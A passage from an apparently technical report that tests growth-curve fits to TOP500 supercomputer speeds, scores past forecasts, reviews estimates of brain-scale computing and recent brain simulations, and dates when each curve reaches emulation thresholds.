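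## What can measures of fit tell us about which curve is right?

Analysts usually report one number for how well a curve fits: R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Let y be the logarithm of performance, ŷ the curve's value at the same date and ȳ the average of all the y. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)².

The upper sum measures how far the machines lie from the curve, and the lower sum measures how far they lie from their average. R² is 1 for a curve that passes through every point and 0 for a flat line at the average.

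R² compares a curve's squared errors with those of a flat line. The speed of the No. 1 machine rose by 7.6 powers of ten between June 1993 and June 2026, so a flat line fits very badly and almost any rising curve gets a high R². Even if machines typically missed a straight line by a factor of three, R² would be about 0.95.

R² also depends on the scale, so values computed on different scales aren't comparable. In the example with five machines, the exponential fitted to raw speeds has an R² above 0.999999 in gigaflop/s, although it puts the CM-5 at little more than half its real speed. The exponential fitted to logarithms is much closer to the CM-5 but has an R² of 0.999 on the logarithmic scale.

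### A high R² and a fivefold error

Suppose that performance follows two straight lines exactly on a log scale. It doubles every 1.05 years from June 1993 to June 2013 and every 2.16 years from then to June 2026, matching No. 1's growth rates in those periods. An analyst who doesn't know about the break fits one line to all 67 half-yearly values.

The single exponential fit has an R² of 0.98, but it is 2.9 times too high in 1993, 3.7 times too low in 2013 and 4.9 times too high in 2026. Its doubling time of 1.27 years is also too short for forecasting, because growth has slowed. If the slower growth continued, the fit would be 46 times too high by 2036.

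A plot of the residuals (y − ŷ) shows the problem. With the right curve, they would scatter around zero with no pattern. Here they form an arch, below zero at both ends and above it in the middle.

### Three curves through twelve machines

The real record shows the same arch. The table takes the No. 1 machine from every third November list, which gives twelve different machines. The first eight speeds come from the 2015 paper by Strohmaier and colleagues, and the rest from the later lists. The last three columns give the measured speed divided by the speed on each fitted curve, so 2 means the machine was twice as fast as the curve.

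| November | No. 1 machine | Speed (teraflop/s) | Straight line | Double exponential | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 0.124 | 0.62 | 2.10 | 1.59 |
| 1996 | CP-PACS | 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 1999 | ASCI Red | 2.38 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.9 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 2005 | BlueGene/L | 281 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1,105 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
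| 2011 | K Computer | 10,510 | 3.42 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| 2014 | Tianhe-2 | 33,863 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93,015 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 442,010 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 2023 | Frontier | 1,194,000 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2,198,400 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The first three machines fall below the straight line, the next seven above it, and the last two below it. The best-fitting double exponential levels off (c = −0.026 per year), and no accelerating curve fits these machines better than the straight line does. In the fit with two straight lines, the lines meet in August 2012, when the doubling time lengthens from 1.06 to 1.90 years.

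A curve with more parameters can bend closer to the data, so a smaller error is not enough to prefer it. The F-test asks whether the improvement is larger than an unnecessary parameter would usually bring. It applies to nested models, where the simpler curve is a special case of the more flexible one. If S₁ and S₂ are the total squared errors of the simple and flexible curves, k₁ and k₂ their numbers of parameters, and n the number of machines,

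F = [(S₁ − S₂)/(k₂ − k₁)] ÷ [S₂/(n − k₂)].

A straight line is the limiting case of a double exponential, so the F-test applies at least approximately. The squared errors are 1.408 for the straight line and 0.376 for the double exponential, which gives an F of 24.7. If the straight line were right and the errors were independent, F would exceed 5.1 only one time in twenty.

The F-test can't compare the double exponential with the two lines, because neither is a special case of the other. Two other scores can, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

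AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k and BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n).

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty that rises with k. In these two formulas, k includes one extra parameter for the size of the scatter, so k is 3, 4 and 5 for the three curves. Lower scores are better, and only the differences between them matter.

| Curve | Squared error | R² | AIC | BIC | Durbin–Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
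| Straight line | 1.408 | 0.980 | −19.7 | −18.3 | 0.56 |
| Double exponential | 0.376 | 0.995 | −33.6 | −31.6 | 1.64 |
| Two lines | 0.212 | 0.997 | −38.5 | −36.0 | 2.02 |

The straight line scores much worse than the other two models on both measures. The two lines score 4.9 better than the double exponential on AIC, but with only twelve machines, AIC needs a correction that adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to each model's score. This reduces the difference to 0.6, which is practically a tie. Both measures also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, although it came from a search, so they probably favor the two lines too much.

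The record therefore gives good evidence that growth slowed, but can't show whether it slowed suddenly or gradually. The difference hardly matters for a ten-year forecast. Extended to November 2036, the two lines give about 110 exaflop/s and the double exponential about 67, while the single straight line gives about 2,000. Estimates of the ceiling differ far more. The double exponential's ceiling here is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, roughly 3,000 times that of the levelling curve through the CM-5, Tianhe-2 and LineShine.

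### Why the usual standard errors are too small

A fitted slope normally comes with a standard error, which indicates how much the slope would vary if chance had scattered the machines differently. For a straight line it is

standard error of b = √[S/(n − 2)] ÷ √[Σ(t − t̄)²].

The straight line through the twelve machines rises by 0.233 powers of ten a year, with a standard error of 0.010. If we add five copies of each row to the table, making 72 rows, the slope stays the same and we have no new information. But the formula now gives a standard error of 0.004, and the double exponential's AIC advantage over the straight line grows from 14 to 93.

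Using every list comes close to doing this, because only 22 machines have held first place on the 68 lists. The sum has a similar problem, because successive lists share most of their machines. Of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list, 473 were also on the June list. If the errors on neighbouring lists have a correlation of 0.8, for example, 68 lists contain about as much information as eight independent observations.

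The Durbin–Watson statistic checks for this. With e for the residuals in order of date, it is

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² ÷ Σeₜ².

The statistic d is close to 2 if neighbouring residuals are unrelated, and close to 0 if they are nearly equal, because the differences in the numerator are then small. For a straight line through twelve points, a value below 0.97 is evidence of positive correlation between neighbouring residuals at the usual 5% level. The line through the twelve machines has a d of 0.56.

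Residuals can be correlated because the curve has the wrong shape or because the same machine appears in the data more than once. In the twelve-machine table, the cause is mostly the shape, since d rises to 2.02 when two lines are fitted instead of one. With all 68 lists, d would be low even for the right curve, because a machine that is above the trend in June is usually still above it in November.

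A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. The analyst fits a curve, draws residuals at random with replacement, adds them to the curve to make an artificial record, and fits again. After thousands of repeats, the spread of the slopes measures the uncertainty in the original slope. Drawing residuals one at a time removes the correlation between successive residuals, so a block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals instead.

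The blocks have to be longer than a machine usually stays at the top, but short enough that the record contains many of them. A 33-year record contains only six or seven five-year blocks that don't overlap, so the bootstrap's estimate is rough. A bootstrap around a straight line also can't account for a future change in the growth rate.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for computing per dollar show this limit. For off-the-shelf computers, they found a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. But the three rates they found in 20-year windows, which ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 years, all lie outside that interval. The interval describes how well the data determine one average rate, but a forecaster also needs to know how much the rate changes. They sensibly used the wider range for their projections, though they labelled it a 95% confidence interval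 too.

### Errors that accumulate

A straight-line fit assumes that each surprise is temporary. LineShine is at less than a quarter of the speed on the straight line through the twelve machines, so a forecast from that line expects the next leaders to make up the whole shortfall as well as continue the old growth. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed a random walk with drift instead:

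yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm and nₜ is that year's random surprise. The next value starts from the last one, so surprises are permanent and add up.

The best estimate of μ in this model uses only the two ends of the fitting window, because the changes in between cancel:

μ = (last y − first y) ÷ m,

where m is the number of yearly changes in the window. So if supercomputers follow a random walk, calculating a growth rate from the first and last lists is not just a shortcut.

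If K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future surprises, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the growth rate exactly, and it dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. (With a short window, K is uncertain too, which multiplies the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3).)

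Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on unit costs, not speeds. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one they pretended to be at some past date, estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the later costs. Doing this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

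The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that part of each year's surprise carried over into the next. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger surprises. Supercomputers have improved faster than nearly everything in the sample, so they may have larger surprises too. However, none of the 53 series tracks supercomputers, and Farmer and Lafond class only four as hardware.

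A second forecasting rule is a weak check on the first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law with Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, and found that their forecast errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Both rules tend to miss changes in the pace of progress.

### Forecasting 2026 from 2008

An out-of-sample test fits a curve to earlier data and measures its error on later data. It is the most direct check on a forecasting method, because extra parameters reduce this error only if they describe a pattern that lasts. One such test would fit each curve to the first six machines in the table, up to November 2008, and measure its error on LineShine in November 2026.

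| Method | R² up to 2008 | Forecast for 2026 (exaflop/s) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.987 | 157 | 71 |
| Double exponential | 0.988 | about 2,100 | about 970 |
| Random walk with drift | – | 61 | 28 |

The double exponential has the highest R² and by far the worst forecast. The best-fitting one in 2008 accelerated slightly, and over eighteen years of extrapolation that acceleration produced an error of nearly a thousandfold. An F-test would have helped here. F for the extra parameter is only 0.2, against a threshold of 10.1, so an analyst in 2008 had no reason to prefer the double exponential over the single one.

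The straight line and the random walk differ more in their stated uncertainty than in their forecasts. The 95% range around the straight line runs from about 1/20 of the forecast to 20 times it, and LineShine falls well outside that range. The random walk's range runs from 1/580 of the forecast to 580 times it, which easily includes LineShine.

So a forecaster using a random walk in 2008 would not have been surprised by performance in 2026, but only because the forecast range was so wide, from 0.1 to 35,000 exaflop/s. Six machines is a very small sample, and more frequent data would narrow both ranges. But the straight line's range would narrow too much if the analyst treated every list as independent.

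### How published forecasts turned out

The forecasts with the shortest horizons did best. Strohmaier and Meuer's 2003 forecast of a petaflop/s machine came true with Roadrunner. Their forecast of 100 teraflop/s by 2005 also came true, when BlueGene/L passed that speed on the June 2005 list.

Sandberg and Bostrom published formulas that can be scored at any date. The table uses their formula for No. 500, with its unit corrected. They gave no formula for No. 1, but they gave one for supercomputer performance per dollar. It is based on Roadrunner's price of about $100 million, and it has performance per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years. Multiplying it by $100 million gives an implied forecast for a machine of Roadrunner's class.

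| June list | No. 1: formula | No. 1: list | Formula ÷ list | No. 500: formula | No. 500: list | Formula ÷ list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 23 petaflop/s | 33.9 petaflop/s | 0.7 | 170 teraflop/s | 96.6 teraflop/s | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 1.80 exaflop/s | 0.416 exaflop/s | 4.3 | 10.4 petaflop/s | 1.23 petaflop/s | 8.4 |
| 2026 | 75 exaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 34 | 351 petaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s | 132 |

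The implied forecast for No. 1 looked too low after five years, but after eighteen it was 34 times too high. If recent leaders cost more than $100 million, the formula's error is larger still, because a fixed budget would have bought less performance than the list shows.

The errors look smaller when measured in years. The formula for No. 1 reaches LineShine's speed in late 2020, so the list is almost six years behind the formula. The formula for No. 500 reaches 2.66 petaflop/s in early 2018, so the last machine is about eight years behind, which is the same error as being off by a hundredfold or more in speed.

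In a table of computing requirements, Sandberg and Bostrom also dated a supercomputer of 10^18 FLOP/s to 2019. The column heading gives a budget of $1 million, but their formula gives that date only with Roadrunner's $100 million. With $1 million, it gives 2026.

Computer Weekly reported that Hans Meuer, in a lecture in April 2012, also predicted the first exaflop/s machine for 2019. He got this date by extending his trend. Performance that doubles every 13.2 months from the K Computer's 10.51 petaflop/s in November 2011 reaches an exaflop/s in early 2019. The November 2021 list still had no such machine, according to The Next Platform, and Frontier became the first in June 2022, at 1.102 exaflop/s. Meuer's seven-year forecast was about three years too early.

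He was too cautious about the bottom of the list. He expected every listed machine to reach a petaflop/s within ten years, and this happened after seven, in June 2019. This doesn't show that his growth rate was right, because if No. 500 had kept doubling every 13 months, the rate Meuer and Gietl had found, it would have passed a petaflop/s by early 2017. His forecast came true even though growth was slower because he had left a large margin.

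Another of Meuer's forecasts is too vague to score. He said that consumer devices would be as powerful as the supercomputers of 2012 within 13 years, or by 2025. The slowest machine on the June 2012 list ran at 60.8 teraflop/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card is faster than that, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. No consumer device comes close to the No. 1 machine of 2012.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed his own predictions and concluded that the trends graphed in his 2005 book, including supercomputer speed, had continued unabated in the six years since he compiled the graphs. For the fastest supercomputers, this was fair at the time. Their speed doubled about every 1.1 years between November 2005 and November 2011, almost as fast as in the previous twelve years. But it doubled only every 1.9 years between November 2011 and November 2026, a slowdown that Kurzweil's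 assessment came too early to detect.

Kurzweil also counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. The "essentially correct" ones include predictions he expected to come true within a few years, on the grounds that his predictions were for decades rather than exact years. By that rule, a prediction of an exaflop/s in 2019 was essentially correct too. Counting hits this way is a poor test of a growth curve, because a forecast can be only a few years off while the curve behind it fits steadily worse.

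### A limit that did not hold

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, Végh (2019) argued that supercomputers had practically reached the limit of what adding processors can achieve. No machine had yet reached an exaflop/s, and he pointed to the many large projects delayed, cancelled or redirected.

The argument starts from Amdahl's law. Suppose that a fraction α of a job can be divided among k processors, while the rest has to run on one processor as the others wait. The job then runs faster than on one processor by a factor of

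S = 1 ÷ [(1 − α) + α/k].

S can't exceed 1/(1 − α), however large k becomes. If one millionth of the work can't be divided, the limit is a million. Végh counts every delay as part of the undivided work, including communication between processors and the work of the operating system. He calculates an effective α for each supercomputer from its number of cores and its efficiency, Rmax ÷ Rpeak.

Multiplying the limit on S by the peak speed of one core gives the highest speed that a design could reach with unlimited cores. For a large machine this simplifies to

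highest speed ≈ Rmax ÷ (1 − Rmax/Rpeak).

Sunway TaihuLight, the leader in 2017, had an Rmax of 93.0 petaflop/s and an Rpeak of 125.4, so its limit comes to about 0.36 exaflop/s. That may be a reasonable ceiling for its design, but not for supercomputers in general, because Fugaku entered the list at 0.416 exaflop/s within a year of the paper.

The calculation assumes that α and the speed of each core stay fixed, but engineers can improve both. Végh recognises that faster processors raise the total, and describes the effective α as measured rather than theoretical. A value measured on existing machines, however, shows only what engineers have achieved so far.

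By his own measure, the limit on S was about 30 million for TaihuLight and is about 56 million for LineShine, which uses ordinary processors without accelerators. LineShine's cores are also much faster. With TOP500's Rmax and Rpeak figures for LineShine, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 11 exaflop/s, 31 times the limit for TaihuLight.

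## How much computing counts as brain-scale?

A growth curve can give a date for brain-scale computing only after someone chooses how many operations per second count as brain-scale. The published estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from about 10^12 to 10^28. They vary this much largely because people counted different things, from image processing in the retina to state changes in single protein molecules.

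The answer also depends on whether the goal is to match the brain or to emulate it. Matching it means performing the same tasks equally well, by any method. Emulating it means modelling its parts and how they interact accurately enough for the model to behave like the original. Matching may take far less computing, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient one.

### Matching what the brain does

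Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because computer vision programs do similar work. He estimated that a program would need 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to do the retina's image processing ten times a second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 for the whole brain and got 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had used the same approach in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

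Moravec's figure is hard to convert precisely into FLOP/s because the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varies by at least a factor of 100 in Sandberg and Bostrom's data on real computers.

In 1999 Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His 2005 book used the rounder 10^16. The 200 is the hardest factor to defend, because nobody knows how many calculations it takes to reproduce what a connection does.

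*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating the requirement. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He finds estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The main dispute is over how much detail is enough. Some experts start from simple neuron models that have had some success and want evidence before adding anything, while others start from the full biophysics and want evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger, but he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

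Moravec used the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, in his case the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it is unclear how much computing would reproduce everything the retina does, and because the rest of the brain may work differently. Some newer neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence.

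The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to cap its computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on about 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If one floating-point operation can do at least as much computing as one bit erasure, that many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, partly because a system can in principle compute without erasing bits, but he still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the limit.

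The fourth method uses the brain's internal communication as evidence of its computing capacity. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are personal probabilities based on limited neuroscience. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of FLOP/s can't be the reason, because the worm has only 302 neurons.

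Carlsmith also assumes that the right software exists. In machine learning, training a model takes much more computing than running it. One of his examples is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a program as capable as a brain might therefore be far too slow to train one.

### Emulating how the brain does it

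Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail for an emulation, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Each level from the fourth to the ninth includes everything in the previous level and adds finer detail. For most levels, they estimate the computing requirement by multiplying the number of items to simulate, the operations per item at each time step, and the number of steps per second. The table lists four of their levels and the memory each would need.

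| Level | What the model tracks | Items | Operations per item per step | Steps per second | Printed total (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's electrical pulses (spikes) and the state of its connections | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
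| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1,000,000 |

The arithmetic is correct for both the population model (10^13 × 1 × 100 = 10^15) and the metabolome (10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25).

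The factors for the spiking network multiply to 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19, ten times the printed total of 10^18. The printed total would be right for 10^14 connections, which is close to the number that more recent work uses, so 10^18 is still a reasonable figure.

For electrophysiology, the printed 10^22 is 10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps per second, which assumes that each compartment needs 1,000 operations per step of a tenth of a millisecond. But the table gives 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21. Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of only 1.2 × 10^18 for the same number of compartments. That estimate is probably a thousand times too low, because it allows 1,200 operations per compartment per second instead of about that many per millisecond.

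Sandberg and Bostrom based the roadmap on a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where they informally polled participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which track the states and locations of protein complexes. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought an emulation would need at least a spiking network to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably the metabolome level or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute.

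Levels 4 to 6 span 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. More precise calculations would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty is about biology. Emulation at a given level is possible only if finer details don't change how the brain behaves, or if a simple rule can replace them, and nobody has shown at which level this is true.

These totals assume emulation in real time, so a computer with a tenth of the required speed could still run the model ten times more slowly. They also leave out the simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment would take several hundred teraflop/s and the body about a hundred. They call the environment's computing needs minuscule compared with the brain's, which is true for spiking networks and more detailed models. But the environment and body together would add roughly half to the 10^15 FLOP/s needed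 for a population model.

### Memory and communication

FLOP/s may be the wrong unit for either target. A computer also has to store the model and move data to the processors in time, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that it can. Memory is the stricter requirement, because a computer without enough of it can't run the model even slowly.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 64 gigabytes of fast memory. The total is about 13,000 terabytes, enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network and even for their electrophysiology model. LineShine's Linpack speed of 2.198 exaflop/s also exceeds their printed requirement for a spiking network.

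The bottleneck would be memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel between memory and processors. If the program reads all 8,000 terabytes at each of 1,000 steps per second, it needs 8 million terabytes per second. LineShine's fast memory can supply about 181,000 terabytes per second, or 1/44 of that, and can hold less than a fifth of the model. Fiala estimated a lower requirement of 256,000 terabytes per second, assuming a tenth as many connections and an update every ten milliseconds, but this still exceeds LineShine's bandwidth.

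A program can avoid most of this traffic by reading a connection only when a spike reaches it. Neurons spike perhaps twice a second on average, and possibly much less often, so the traffic would fall to at most 16,000 terabytes per second. But the connections it needs at any moment are scattered across memory, and computers fetch scattered data much more slowly than long continuous blocks.

Linpack scores don't reflect this problem because the benchmark does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. LineShine can perform about 15 operations in the time its fast memory takes to deliver one byte. The spiking network needs only 10 operations for every 8 bytes, so the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data.

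Older hardware trends made the imbalance worse. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* avoids FLOP/s altogether and compares communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark gives a computer a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and measures how many links it follows per second as it searches outward from a starting point. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are the links. The equivalent rate is

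synapses × average spikes per second = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that less than a square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, can produce a billion synaptic events per second. A human cortex has an area of about 200,000 square millimetres, so as a rough check, it could produce at least 2 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, which is inside AI Impacts' range.

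The fastest computer on this benchmark in November 2014 was Sequoia, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That is between 1/28 and slightly more than 1 times the brain's rate. Sequoia's Linpack speed was 16 times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. A computer can therefore look well past brain scale in FLOP/s and still fall short in communication.

The comparison assumes that one link traversal is about as informative as one spike, and it ignores signals inside neurons. A point in the benchmark has 32 links on average, while AI Impacts gives each neuron 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, and notes that the brain may be an easier case because more of its connections are local. Based on the AI Impacts estimate, Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes to between 2 and 56 operations for each spike that crosses a synapse.

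### The largest simulations so far

Simulations of large parts of the brain offer a partial check on these estimates. In the table, a point neuron is a neuron modeled as a single unit, as in a spiking network. Neurons modeled with many compartments belong to the electrophysiology level.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 times slower than real time |
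| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | JUSUF, 32 GPUs | About 15 times slower |
| Network the size of the human cortex (2025) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | Projection only |
| CerebroSim, human brain (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The mouse and macaque models have almost the same number of synapses, but the macaque model ran on 32 graphics processors and the mouse model on more than 145,000 nodes of a former No. 1 supercomputer. Much of the difference comes from the extra detail in each mouse neuron. Counts of neurons and synapses are therefore a poor guide to how much computing a simulation took. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that IBM's C2 program had already run a mouse-scale cortex of 8 million simpler neurons on 4,096 BlueGene/L processors, ten times slower than real time.

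The mouse simulation is the best available test of the electrophysiology estimate. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, which helped build the simulation, says the model covers 86 connected brain regions. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s. Two secondary accounts, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) and *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, say it takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

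If both numbers describe the same run, real-time simulation would take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Scaling by synapse count gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a human brain with 10^14 synapses, and 9 × 10^21 with Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^15. The second figure is very close to their 2008 estimate of 10^22. This agreement lends their estimate some support, but the result depends strongly on the number of compartments per neuron, which the programmers choose.

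In a 2025 paper, Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Press reports have made this work sound further along than it was. Futurism, for example, reported that the team had demonstrated such a network. The team estimated memory use and set-up time for large networks by having a few processors build only their own shares of the network, which does not simulate any brain activity. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 graphics processors on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, enough for about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

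CerebroSim ran at human scale in 2026, when Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine at a sustained 24.44 petaflop/s. That is 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes they used, whereas LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on Linpack. The mouse simulation ran at less than 2% of Fugaku's Linpack speed. A machine's TOP500 speed is therefore 60 to 90 times its usable speed for this kind of work.

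The reasons are those the bandwidth calculation suggests. Feng and colleagues found that memory was the main limit on delivering spikes. The network also ran below full speed, because messages averaged only 357 bytes and the links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. The program needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit the model in memory. Those nodes have about 2,650 terabytes, roughly three times what Sandberg and Bostrom's eight bytes per connection would imply for 100 trillion synapses.

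We can't use CerebroSim to confirm the 10^18 FLOP/s estimate for a spiking network, because Feng and colleagues don't say how much simulated time their runs covered. Sandberg and Bostrom's factors imply that simulating 100 trillion synapses in real time takes 10^18 FLOP/s, so a program sustaining 24.44 petaflop/s would take 41 seconds to simulate one second. CerebroSim's actual slowdown could be smaller, because it processes a synapse only when a spike arrives.

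It is also a simpler model than Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Brain scans determine how many neurons each small region has and how densely the regions connect, but the program chooses the individual connections at random. This lets it save a lot of memory by recreating a synapse from a random seed whenever it is needed to transmit a spike, instead of storing it. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did something similar because he could not store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights. An emulation of a particular person would have to store the connections, because no random seed would reproduce the ones that the person's life had shaped.

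None of these simulations tests the estimates for matching the brain, because none of the simulated networks performs the tasks a brain does. The simulations also don't show which level of detail an emulation needs, because that would require comparing a simulation with recordings from the same brain, and those recordings don't exist. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), nobody has recorded any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons, and data are now a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms. The report describes faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, as increasingly plausible within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

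Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. LineShine already has enough memory for the spiking and electrophysiology models in the 2008 roadmap, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

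## When does each curve reach brain scale?

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster picks a threshold and solves the curve's equation for time. On a single exponential the answer is

t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C ÷ P₀),

where C is the threshold in FLOP/s, P₀ is the speed on the curve at date t₀, and D is the decade time. The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases still to come, and each one takes D years.

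The curve through the CM-5 and Tianhe-2, for example, rises tenfold every 3.48 years. Getting from Tianhe-2's 33.86 petaflop/s to 10^22 FLOP/s takes 5.47 tenfold increases, or 19.0 years, so the curve reaches that level in mid-2032.

A double exponential, log₁₀ P = a + b·e^(ct), reaches C at

t = (1/c) × ln[(log₁₀ C − a) ÷ b].

Here t is measured in years from the fit's zero date. A levelling curve never reaches a threshold above its ceiling, because the bracket is then negative and has no real logarithm.

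The usual thresholds for emulating a brain, which AI Impacts (2015) takes from the 2008 roadmap, are 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Frontier passed the lowest in June 2022, and TOP500 (2026) lists five machines above it. The thresholds for matching the brain's abilities are mostly lower, and Roadrunner reached Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. A table of future dates is therefore needed only for the emulation thresholds of 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

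### Dates for the fastest machine

| Curve for No. 1 | Reaches 10^22 | Reaches 10^25 | Years from 10^22 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential, 1993–2013 | mid-2032 | late 2042 | 3.5 |
| Single exponential, 1993–2026 | late 2039 | late 2052 | 4.3 |
| Single exponential, 2013–2026 | late 2052 | early 2074 | 7.2 |
| Accelerating double exponential, 1976–2013 | late 2024 | mid-2029 | 1.7 |
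| Levelling double exponential, 1993–2026, three machines | never | never | – |
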